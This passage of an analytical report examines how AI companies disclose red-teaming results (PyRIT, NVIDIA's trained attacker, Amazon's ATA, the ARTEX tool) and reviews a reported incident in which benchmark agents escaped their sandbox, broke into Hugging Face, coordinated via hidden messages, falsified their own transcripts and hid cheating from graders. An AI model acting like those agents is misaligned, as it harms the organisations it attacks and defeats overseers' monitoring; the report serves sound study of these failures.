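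## Attack tools that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon released or described

Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon have each disclosed an automated attack system. Microsoft released its software, researchers at NVIDIA published a training method, and Amazon announced what its internal system had achieved. Each disclosure gives readers much less information about how well the company's own AI products resist attack than Anthropic's system cards give about Anthropic's.

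### Microsoft's PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is a kit for building automated attackers. Microsoft released it in February 2024 so that security professionals and engineers could look for risks in their own AI systems (Microsoft, 2024). The code is open source under a permissive licence, so anyone can use and change it.

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

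- Targets connect PyRIT to the model under attack.
- Datasets supply prompts and templates.
- Converters rewrite a prompt, for example by translating it.
- Scorers judge the replies.
- Memory records every exchange.
- Orchestrators combine the other parts into a complete attack.

The user supplies the goal, access to the target and usually a language model to write the attacks. PyRIT has ready-made versions of many published methods, including TAP, which Google adapted to attack Gemini. It can also send attacks by email, so the developer of the office worker's email assistant could use it to send planted instructions to a test mailbox.

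The team demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. With GPT-4o writing the attacks, PyRIT got the passwords for the first four of ten levels. The paper includes the instructions given to GPT-4o and sample conversations, so anyone can repeat the test while the game is online. It does not report how many attempts GPT-4o needed or how it did on the harder levels.

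Microsoft has kept developing PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes a version built into its Azure cloud service, and Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new PyRIT release from September 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and lets engineers write repeatable security tests while developing an agent. One aim is to make incidents reproducible and fixes verifiable, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026). An outsider could verify a fix this way only if the company published the test as well as the tool.

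### Why the tool does not reveal Microsoft's results

Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, but the software doesn't include the team's records. Someone who attacks a Microsoft product with it gets a new result, which depends on the attacker model, the goals, the scorer and the version of the product. That result can't show what problems Microsoft found before release or whether it fixed them.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It presents five case studies but does not name the systems or give failure rates for individual products.

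In one case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. The paper includes four of the images but not the totals from this labelling, which the team must have had.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from benchmarking because a red team looks for new kinds of harm in a particular product. This is a good reason not to rank products by red-team results, but it does not explain why Microsoft did not report how many operations found a serious flaw or how many of those flaws the product teams fixed.

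PyRIT also covers only part of the red team's work. In one operation, the team extracted private user data by combining several prompt injections it had written by hand. In another, it found an ordinary software flaw in an outdated video-processing component. Someone who ran only PyRIT's ready-made attacks would probably miss both.

Microsoft disclosed more about Phi-3, a family of small, openly released models. The red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models across 15 categories of harm, and Microsoft retrained the models in response. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report a significant drop in harmful replies in every category and chart the rates before and after for seven. They warn that the percentages are "inflated" because the team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful replies. Outsiders can attack the released Phi-3 models, but they would need the original prompts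 and the earlier versions to check the improvement.

In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts. The alliance may bring some outsiders closer to Microsoft's own testing.

### NVIDIA's method for training an attacker

NVIDIA develops Garak, the other open-source tool that Vassilev and colleagues mention. It contains known attacks and detectors that check whether an attack worked. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used Garak's goals and detectors to study the harder problem of training an attacker that can pursue any goal described in plain language.

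Earlier trained attackers mostly learned to provoke replies that a content filter would flag, such as insults. A filter of this kind is little help if the goal is, say, to make a model write code that relies on software packages that do not exist. The NVIDIA team therefore had a language model create a separate test for each goal. Training works as follows:

1. A large model receives the goal and writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for judging success.
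2. The attacker, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B, writes an attack based on one example and one disguise.
3. The target replies, and a judge answers the questions about the reply.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker. In the best setup, a successful attack earned 1, a failed attack earned 0 and badly formatted output earned −0.2.

The team trained the attacker on 15 goals and held out six others, which all involved code or hidden control characters. On the training goals, an average of 85% of its attacks worked, compared with 33.89% for the same model without training. On the held-out goals, the rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Training therefore helped the attacker with new goals, but much less than with the goals it had practised.

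The two pairs of figures are not fully comparable, because the team judged the attacks differently. For the training goals, a model applied the same questions that had determined the attacker's rewards. For the held-out goals, the team used Garak's detectors, which are ordinary programs and produce both false positives and false negatives. The malware detector, for example, only checks whether the reply contains code, and it missed code in some programming languages. For some held-out goals, no attack succeeded, because the large model had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else.

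How the team chose its best attacker may also have affected the results. It picked the version that did best on the training goals, but a version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge these problems and report what failed. Training made the successful attacks slightly less varied. An extra reward for variety, with a similar purpose to the one Beutel and colleagues used at OpenAI, helped in one setup but made training collapse in another. Every result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be chance.

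Another laboratory could repeat the work with fairly little compute. The paper includes the prompt templates and training settings, and the starting models are public. Each pass through the data took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, and the best attacker needed three passes, or roughly 720 GPU hours.

However, the team does not intend to publish any data beyond the examples printed in the paper, and the paper does not mention releasing the trained attacker. Other researchers can test the method, but they can't check the 85% figure on the same prompts.

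The paper also contains no results for NVIDIA's own models. The team tested its attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3. It left for later work whether training a model on these attacks would make the model harder to attack, which is the main benefit OpenAI claims for GPT-Red.

### Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis

Amazon's system, Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA), attacks ordinary computer systems, not AI models. Its AI agents try out intrusion techniques in an isolated imitation of Amazon's systems. Other agents check whether Amazon's detection rules flag the intrusion, and write better rules if they do not. A person must approve any change before Amazon uses it.

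Amazon's AI agent project began at an internal hackathon in August 2024, where engineers built a prototype in 48 hours. Amazon describes the project in its post *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats*. Press reports in November 2025, such as Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats*, gave less detail and mostly repeated the company's claims.

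The most useful idea in the post is that ATA checks whether an attack worked by using logs from real commands that the attacking agents run on test machines. An agent can't earn credit just by claiming success, which reduces the grader problem that affected OpenAI's and NVIDIA's attackers.

Amazon's main example is the reverse shell, in which a hijacked computer opens a connection to the attacker and runs the commands the attacker sends back. The table lists Amazon's main figures and one that SiliconANGLE (2025) took from a Wired report.

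| Amazon's figure | What an outsider would need to test it |
|---|---|
| 37 working variations of the reverse shell | The variations, or logs of the runs |
| An improved rule with precision and recall of 1.00 | The rule, the 64 variants used to test it and an hour of production data |
| Failed attacks usually succeed within three revisions | Logs of all the runs |
| About four hours of work instead of weeks, a 96% reduction | Time records for both processes |
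| More than 200 hacking methods tested in 90 minutes | The list of methods and access to ATA |

Amazon's post includes none of this material, so outsiders can't test any of the figures directly. They could build a similar system, but they couldn't infer much about Amazon's results from their own.

The detection rule's perfect scores are limited evidence of how well it works. Recall of 1.00 means the rule caught every attack in the test, but ATA had generated those attacks itself. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 have the same circularity. Precision of 1.00 means the rule raised no false alarms, but Amazon checked it against only one hour of production data, and a rule that raised one false alarm a day would probably pass that test.

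The 96% reduction to four hours implies that the work used to take about 100 hours. Amazon does not explain how it measured the reduction or whether the four hours include the human review.

Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026) describes a related product that Amazon sells, an agent for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Amazon claims the agent does in one or two days work that would otherwise take two to six weeks. Customers can check that claim on their own applications, but the results would not confirm the figures for ATA.

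### What an outsider gets from each

The developer of an email assistant would probably get the most from PyRIT, which can start attacking the assistant once someone connects the two. NVIDIA's method requires much more work, but it could produce an attacker for goals that the ready-made attacks do not cover. Amazon's post includes nothing the developer could run, but the developer could borrow its idea of checking logs.

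The attack tools that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon have released or described are little help to customers deciding whether to trust these companies' own AI products. Microsoft has given outsiders far more that they can use than Amazon has, but its customers still can't look up how often attacks on Copilot succeed.

### Whether released tools have caused harm

Companies that keep their attack systems private usually cite the risk of misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge the same risk in PyRIT, writing that it can use powerful models without safeguards to jailbreak a target model automatically.

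The clearest evidence of harm comes from ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool unconnected to the three companies. An anonymous developer released it in July 2026. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out a network intrusion. In November, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

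Some of the other figures are less certain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a separate attack on a backup service gave intruders access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes only attempts to sign in to that many customers' systems. Many attacks also fail. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign in which the agents exchanged about 400,000 messages and earned the attacker nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful response from a server for a successful theft.

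The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but by then people had copied the code more than 12,000 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a count of more than 130 variants in November.

It is harder to tell how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Criminals already had other tools, and Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing techniques. But the FBI concluded that it saves attackers time and lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated intrusions. ARTEX suggests that combining and automating known techniques can itself help attackers. Releasing a tool may therefore be unsafe even if, as defenders of open release often argue, it contains only what criminals could already find.

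That argument applies to PyRIT too, since many of its attacks come from published papers and a public website. Press accounts of the AI tools that criminals use name several open frameworks besides ARTEX, but not PyRIT or Garak. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that finds an intruder in its network has a reason to investigate and report it, but there may be no victim to notice when someone jailbreaks a chatbot in private.

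ARTEX and PyRIT also depend on models from elsewhere. One ARTEX user who ran into the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 switched to more permissive Chinese models. Releasing a trained attacker such as GPT-Red could be considerably riskier, because it would give away the model's skill as well as the software around it.

Defenders also benefit from open tools. Help Net Security reports that a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal application at the software company WorkOS, which then started using ARTEX to test its own systems. The public reports count intrusions but not the flaws that defenders found and fixed with the same tool, so they can't show whether the release did more harm than good.

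## Reports on tests that attacked outside companies

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it intended the agents to attack only practice targets.

OpenAI could have kept GPT-Red's attacks on its own models private, but it could not do the same with this attack. Hugging Face had its own logs and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

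### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing an internal system that agents had taken over |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 15 | OpenAI announced GPT-Red |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
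| July 20 | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a joint one |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended. The company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, that it did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

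OpenAI made the connection through a separate alert about its own systems on July 19. According to its technical report, OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI went public a day later, five days after Hugging Face did, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI (2026) titled its post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Readers could not tell from the title alone that OpenAI's models were the attackers.

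OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it could have known about the danger much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store, so it rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. OpenAI writes in the technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

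Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The public learned of the attack within days but didn't learn until August about the events of May and June, which arguably reveal more about how OpenAI runs its tests.

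OpenAI announced GPT-Red two days after the attack ended and five days before it made the connection. The technical report doesn't mention GPT-Red. It attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and also to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol's part in the attack is still relevant to OpenAI's claims about prompt injection, because OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks to ignore instructions from strangers. Some Sol agents read messages from unknown agents and joined in what those agents were doing. These Sol agents had their own reasons to cooperate, so this was not an ordinary prompt injection. But OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more robust to messages from unverified channels, which suggests that it sees a related weakness.

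### From the first post to the full reports

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies wanted more details than OpenAI's first post had given. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Five days later, OpenAI named the outsiders it was working with: METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike.

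By then, Hugging Face had published a much fuller timeline. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, published its own detailed reconstruction about four weeks later, but it had more to reconstruct, including the agents' reasoning and several months of earlier activity.

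Some of the early accounts changed after publication. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one edit replaced a strong claim about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. OpenAI added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services, and that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. The technical report complicates the point about Astra, because it describes how a different model from the same family used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so both statements can be true, but the earlier one was more reassuring on its own.

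### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist wrote the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

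They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run experiments on the research model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

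OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on their first visit and later added about 200. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. For most of the messages about the attack, they could not find the agent that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set.

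The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages and traced all but one to an agent in the larger collection. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Comparing two sets of records that should match, as they did here, is a good way to check whether a company has handed over a fair selection.

The extra data also changed the findings, because the investigators did not discover until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this result, one of their most important, if they had published after the planned two days.

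The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately deceptive, though they noticed no specific case.

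OpenAI switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for this work because they had interfered with it. Hugging Face had run into the same problem in July, when commercial models refused to process its attack logs. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on its own computers.

### The terms of the agreement

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and the role of the benchmark. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark, which was reasonable because a benchmark with impossible tasks can push agents towards cheating. But the questions did not cover how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour.

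METR had previously argued that a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the company's planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its six days at OpenAI's offices were too short to cover all of this. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's handling of the incident.

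OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators gave OpenAI a private version with more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because the investigators would have struggled to say so honestly if OpenAI had cut a major finding. But readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

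OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They write that the risk that such a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

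### Where the accounts agree and disagree

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs of its own systems | Its own transcripts, logs and staff | Transcripts, messages and interviews supplied by OpenAI |
| Period covered | The intrusion | April to July | Mostly July 7–13 |
| Number of agents | Refers to one agent or agent system | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
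| Main motive | Cheating on the test | Finding solutions to the test | Learning how the grader worked |
| OpenAI's response | Not covered | Described by OpenAI | Outside the agreed scope |

The accounts agree that agents in a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test, and that nobody had told them to attack it. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the research model was mainly responsible and estimate that it accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

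The outside investigators' most important addition is the number of agents, about 700, which only they made public. OpenAI had the records needed for this count, but it describes a "collective" of agents without giving their number. Hugging Face could see only the actions that reached its systems, so the agents' work could look like that of one attacker.

The accounts differ on the motive. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agent thought the platform might host solutions to the test. OpenAI also writes that the models tried to find or steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already knew how to produce the answers. The agents expected the grader to check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped that records on Hugging Face would reveal how the grader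 worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, also reports that agents tried to hide their cheating from the grader, which fits this explanation. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are looking for how they will be graded.

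The accounts conflict more sharply over falsified transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate transcripts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsely recorded its own action. The examples they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they were in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied as the real record.

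OpenAI may mean only that no agent managed to erase or rewrite earlier entries, and the investigators did not see that happen either. Or its graders and monitors may use different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the discrepancy. OpenAI should explain it, because the company now relies heavily on monitoring agents' reasoning and actions to prevent another incident.

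The figures for impossible tasks also don't match. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that agents cannot solve 30–40% of the tasks in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the developers are right, models must have passed some of the impossible tasks. The missing check could explain this, since without it an agent could pass by using a different flaw from the intended one. Both reports still support the view that such tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model has solved.

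### The claims that rest on OpenAI's word

OpenAI's most reassuring claims are about its safeguards. It writes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also claims that the instructions and software used in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It attributes this effect to ChatGPT's software in one place and to the software of Codex, its coding product, in another.

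Wijk and colleagues thought that the filters on OpenAI's products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. OpenAI describes some of its experiments as preliminary. The monitoring result also has a weakness similar to that of OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

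OpenAI also gives the only detailed account of the missed warnings and of the training that encouraged the behaviour. It reports, for example, that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that some earned a reward. Both admissions are against OpenAI's interest, which makes them more believable. But OpenAI could have left out other embarrassing facts, and the investigators had no mandate to look for them.

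CrowdStrike may have checked more of the security findings. OpenAI writes that CrowdStrike helped validate key findings but does not specify which. CrowdStrike was also working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its role was very different from that of investigators who publish under their own names.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three other AI companies had cases of their own. Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins at three organisations on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first post. Meta's case became public on August 5. Google confirmed a case from May only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in September.

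| Case | First public account | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 | Three days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | OpenAI, July 21 | Eight days |
| Google's case | *Wall Street Journal*, September | About four months |

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and the news about Meta all came within about two weeks. The attack on Hugging Face may have led the other companies to search their records, or it may have made them more willing to publish what they already knew, but the dates alone don't show which.

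Google's case happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but Google did not confirm it publicly while its competitors' cases were in the news. It may have informed the affected party privately, as is usual for security flaws. Until September, public reports included no incidents involving Google.

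## Comparing the accounts and their numbers

The accounts described so far vary widely in how much information they give. The table compares four of them: OpenAI's post about the Atlas browser, its post and paper on GPT-Red, Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. It leaves out NVIDIA and Amazon because they did not report attacks on their own AI models, and Microsoft because its rates are for its small Phi-3 models rather than for products such as Copilot.

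| | Atlas | GPT-Red | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Suggested by examples | Stated | Stated, with formulas | Stated |
| Attacker's access | Full reasoning and actions | Stated, but varied between tasks | Stated for each method | Partly stated |
| Number of attempts | Not given | Given for some tests | Given for each attack | Given |
| What the rate is a share of | No rate | Scenarios in some tests, attempts in others | Test conversations | Attempts and scenarios |
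| Baseline | None | Humans, GPT-5.5, older models | Gemini 2.0 | Older models, and the model without safeguards |
| Failures | One example | Up to almost half of held-out attacks | Up to 94.6% of conversations | Up to 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Cost to usefulness | Not given | Said to be nil, without figures | One general score | Not given for the browser safeguards |
| Outside involvement | None described | Scenarios from an outside competition | None described | An outside company's attacker |

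All four accounts describe, at least roughly, who the attacker is and what it can see, and the three that include rates also include something to compare them with. Both of OpenAI's accounts include sample attacks, and Shi and colleagues printed injections from each of their methods.

The biggest gap in the accounts is data on how much defending a model against attacks reduces its usefulness. Google's only such figure for the finished Gemini 2.5 is its score on a public chatbot leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. This score and OpenAI's general tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that serious damage to the models is unlikely, but they could easily miss a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

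Incident reports can have a similar gap. OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test that began on July 25, 2026. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. These counts alone can't show that Sol was less likely to exceed the permitted scope, because the other models may have had many more runs.

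### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when comparing two attack success rates can show which model is safer or which attack is stronger. In its medical analogy, doctors compare the share of patients alive after three years on an old treatment with the share alive after two years on a new one. Recruiting more patients would not make the comparison valid, because the two figures measure different things.

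An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability. Readers can compare two rates if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities are ones that it makes sense to compare.
- Measurement validity: each rate measures its own probability accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the probability using a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, the goals an attacker might have and how common each one is, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as access and resources. The tester must also decide how to combine attempts, for example by counting one try at each goal or the best of many. Changing any of these choices can change the probability.

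One of their examples of an invalid comparison comes from a study of jailbreaks against Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta. The researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a well-known rival, GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The researchers ran this search for 500 steps and then judged a single reply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The researchers tried 49 settings, collected eight replies with each, and judged only the most promising of the 392.

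If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful. Much of the gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come from the number of replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by collecting 49 replies at every setting for each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% at nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose at settings that made replies more random. They also sent each request in another set 50 times, unaltered, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is imperfect, but a new attack should still have to beat simple repetition.

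OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with humans has the same problem if, as seems likely, the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 13% is an average over individual attacks. Comparisons between companies are harder still. Google's figure of 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 is the share of test conversations in which the single best injection, found after a search of about 2,000 queries, stole the user's secret. Anthropic's figure of 3.70% for Opus 5 as a browser agent is the success rate across all attempts, so readers can't rank Gemini and Claude from these two numbers.

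### Errors in judging success

Two rates that count the same thing can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a test will show on average:

measured rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

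In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models each succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rate is 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. The judge wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks on the first model as successes, compared with 16% on the second, and it misses more of the real successes on the second. Because the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each type of attack.

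False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. If a grader wrongly counted 1% of failed attacks as successes, a true attack success rate of 0.05% would appear to be about 1.05%. OpenAI's published figure of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't contain many false alarms, because they would have pushed it up. It could still be too low if the grader missed real successes.

The goals can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from an earlier benchmark. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would score very badly, mostly for acceptable behaviour. In a similar case, GPT-Red asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as breaking a rule against symbols.

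### What repetition does to a low rate

A low rate per attempt may give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. The table applies the formula to the two rates for Sol in OpenAI's system card, 0.05% for direct injections and 3.77% for indirect ones.

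| Attempts | At 0.05% per attempt | At 3.77% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |

At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 attempts, compared with nearly 1,400 at 0.05%. A rate that sounds negligible for one attempt may therefore matter when an attacker can automate many. These figures are not forecasts for real products because, as TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in production.

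Real attempts are not independent, however. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in those, and a second success in the same scenario doesn't add to the number of scenarios broken. The next table compares the formula's predictions with test results for two Claude models. The first row uses data from the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and assumes that participants spread about 12,000 attempts evenly over 37 scenarios.

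| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition | 0.5% | About 324 | 30 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The formula always overestimates the share of scenarios broken, because uneven difficulty can only lower that share when the average success rate and the number of attempts per scenario stay the same. In an extreme case, the average would be 3.77% if attacks succeeded 37.7% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. A hundred attempts at each scenario would then break 10% of them, while the formula predicts 98%.

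An attacker who learns from failed drafts, as in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, may be much more likely to succeed on later attempts than on earlier ones. A success rate averaged over the whole search does not show this improvement.

Once an attack has worked, the average success rate is a poor guide to how often it will work again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who sent such an email to 1,000 assistants in the same situation might expect about 500 successes, compared with the five expected from an average rate of 0.5%. Some attacks also work in new situations. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

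A company may also notice repeated failures and block the account, which would reduce the attacker's chances. So the formula probably overstates how many different scenarios an attacker can break, but it can greatly understate the danger from someone who studies one weak scenario and reuses what works. Readers would not have to guess if companies published the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

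### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The result of a test with fixed attacks depends heavily on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues tried their set of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Only 44 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but these were unusually strong, working between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

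Most of the set came from attacks on weaker models, so a strong model can do well on it fairly easily. Opus 4.5 failed on only 2.5% of the set, although people who could adapt their attacks had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks from this competition likewise may not mean that it would resist people who can adapt their attacks.

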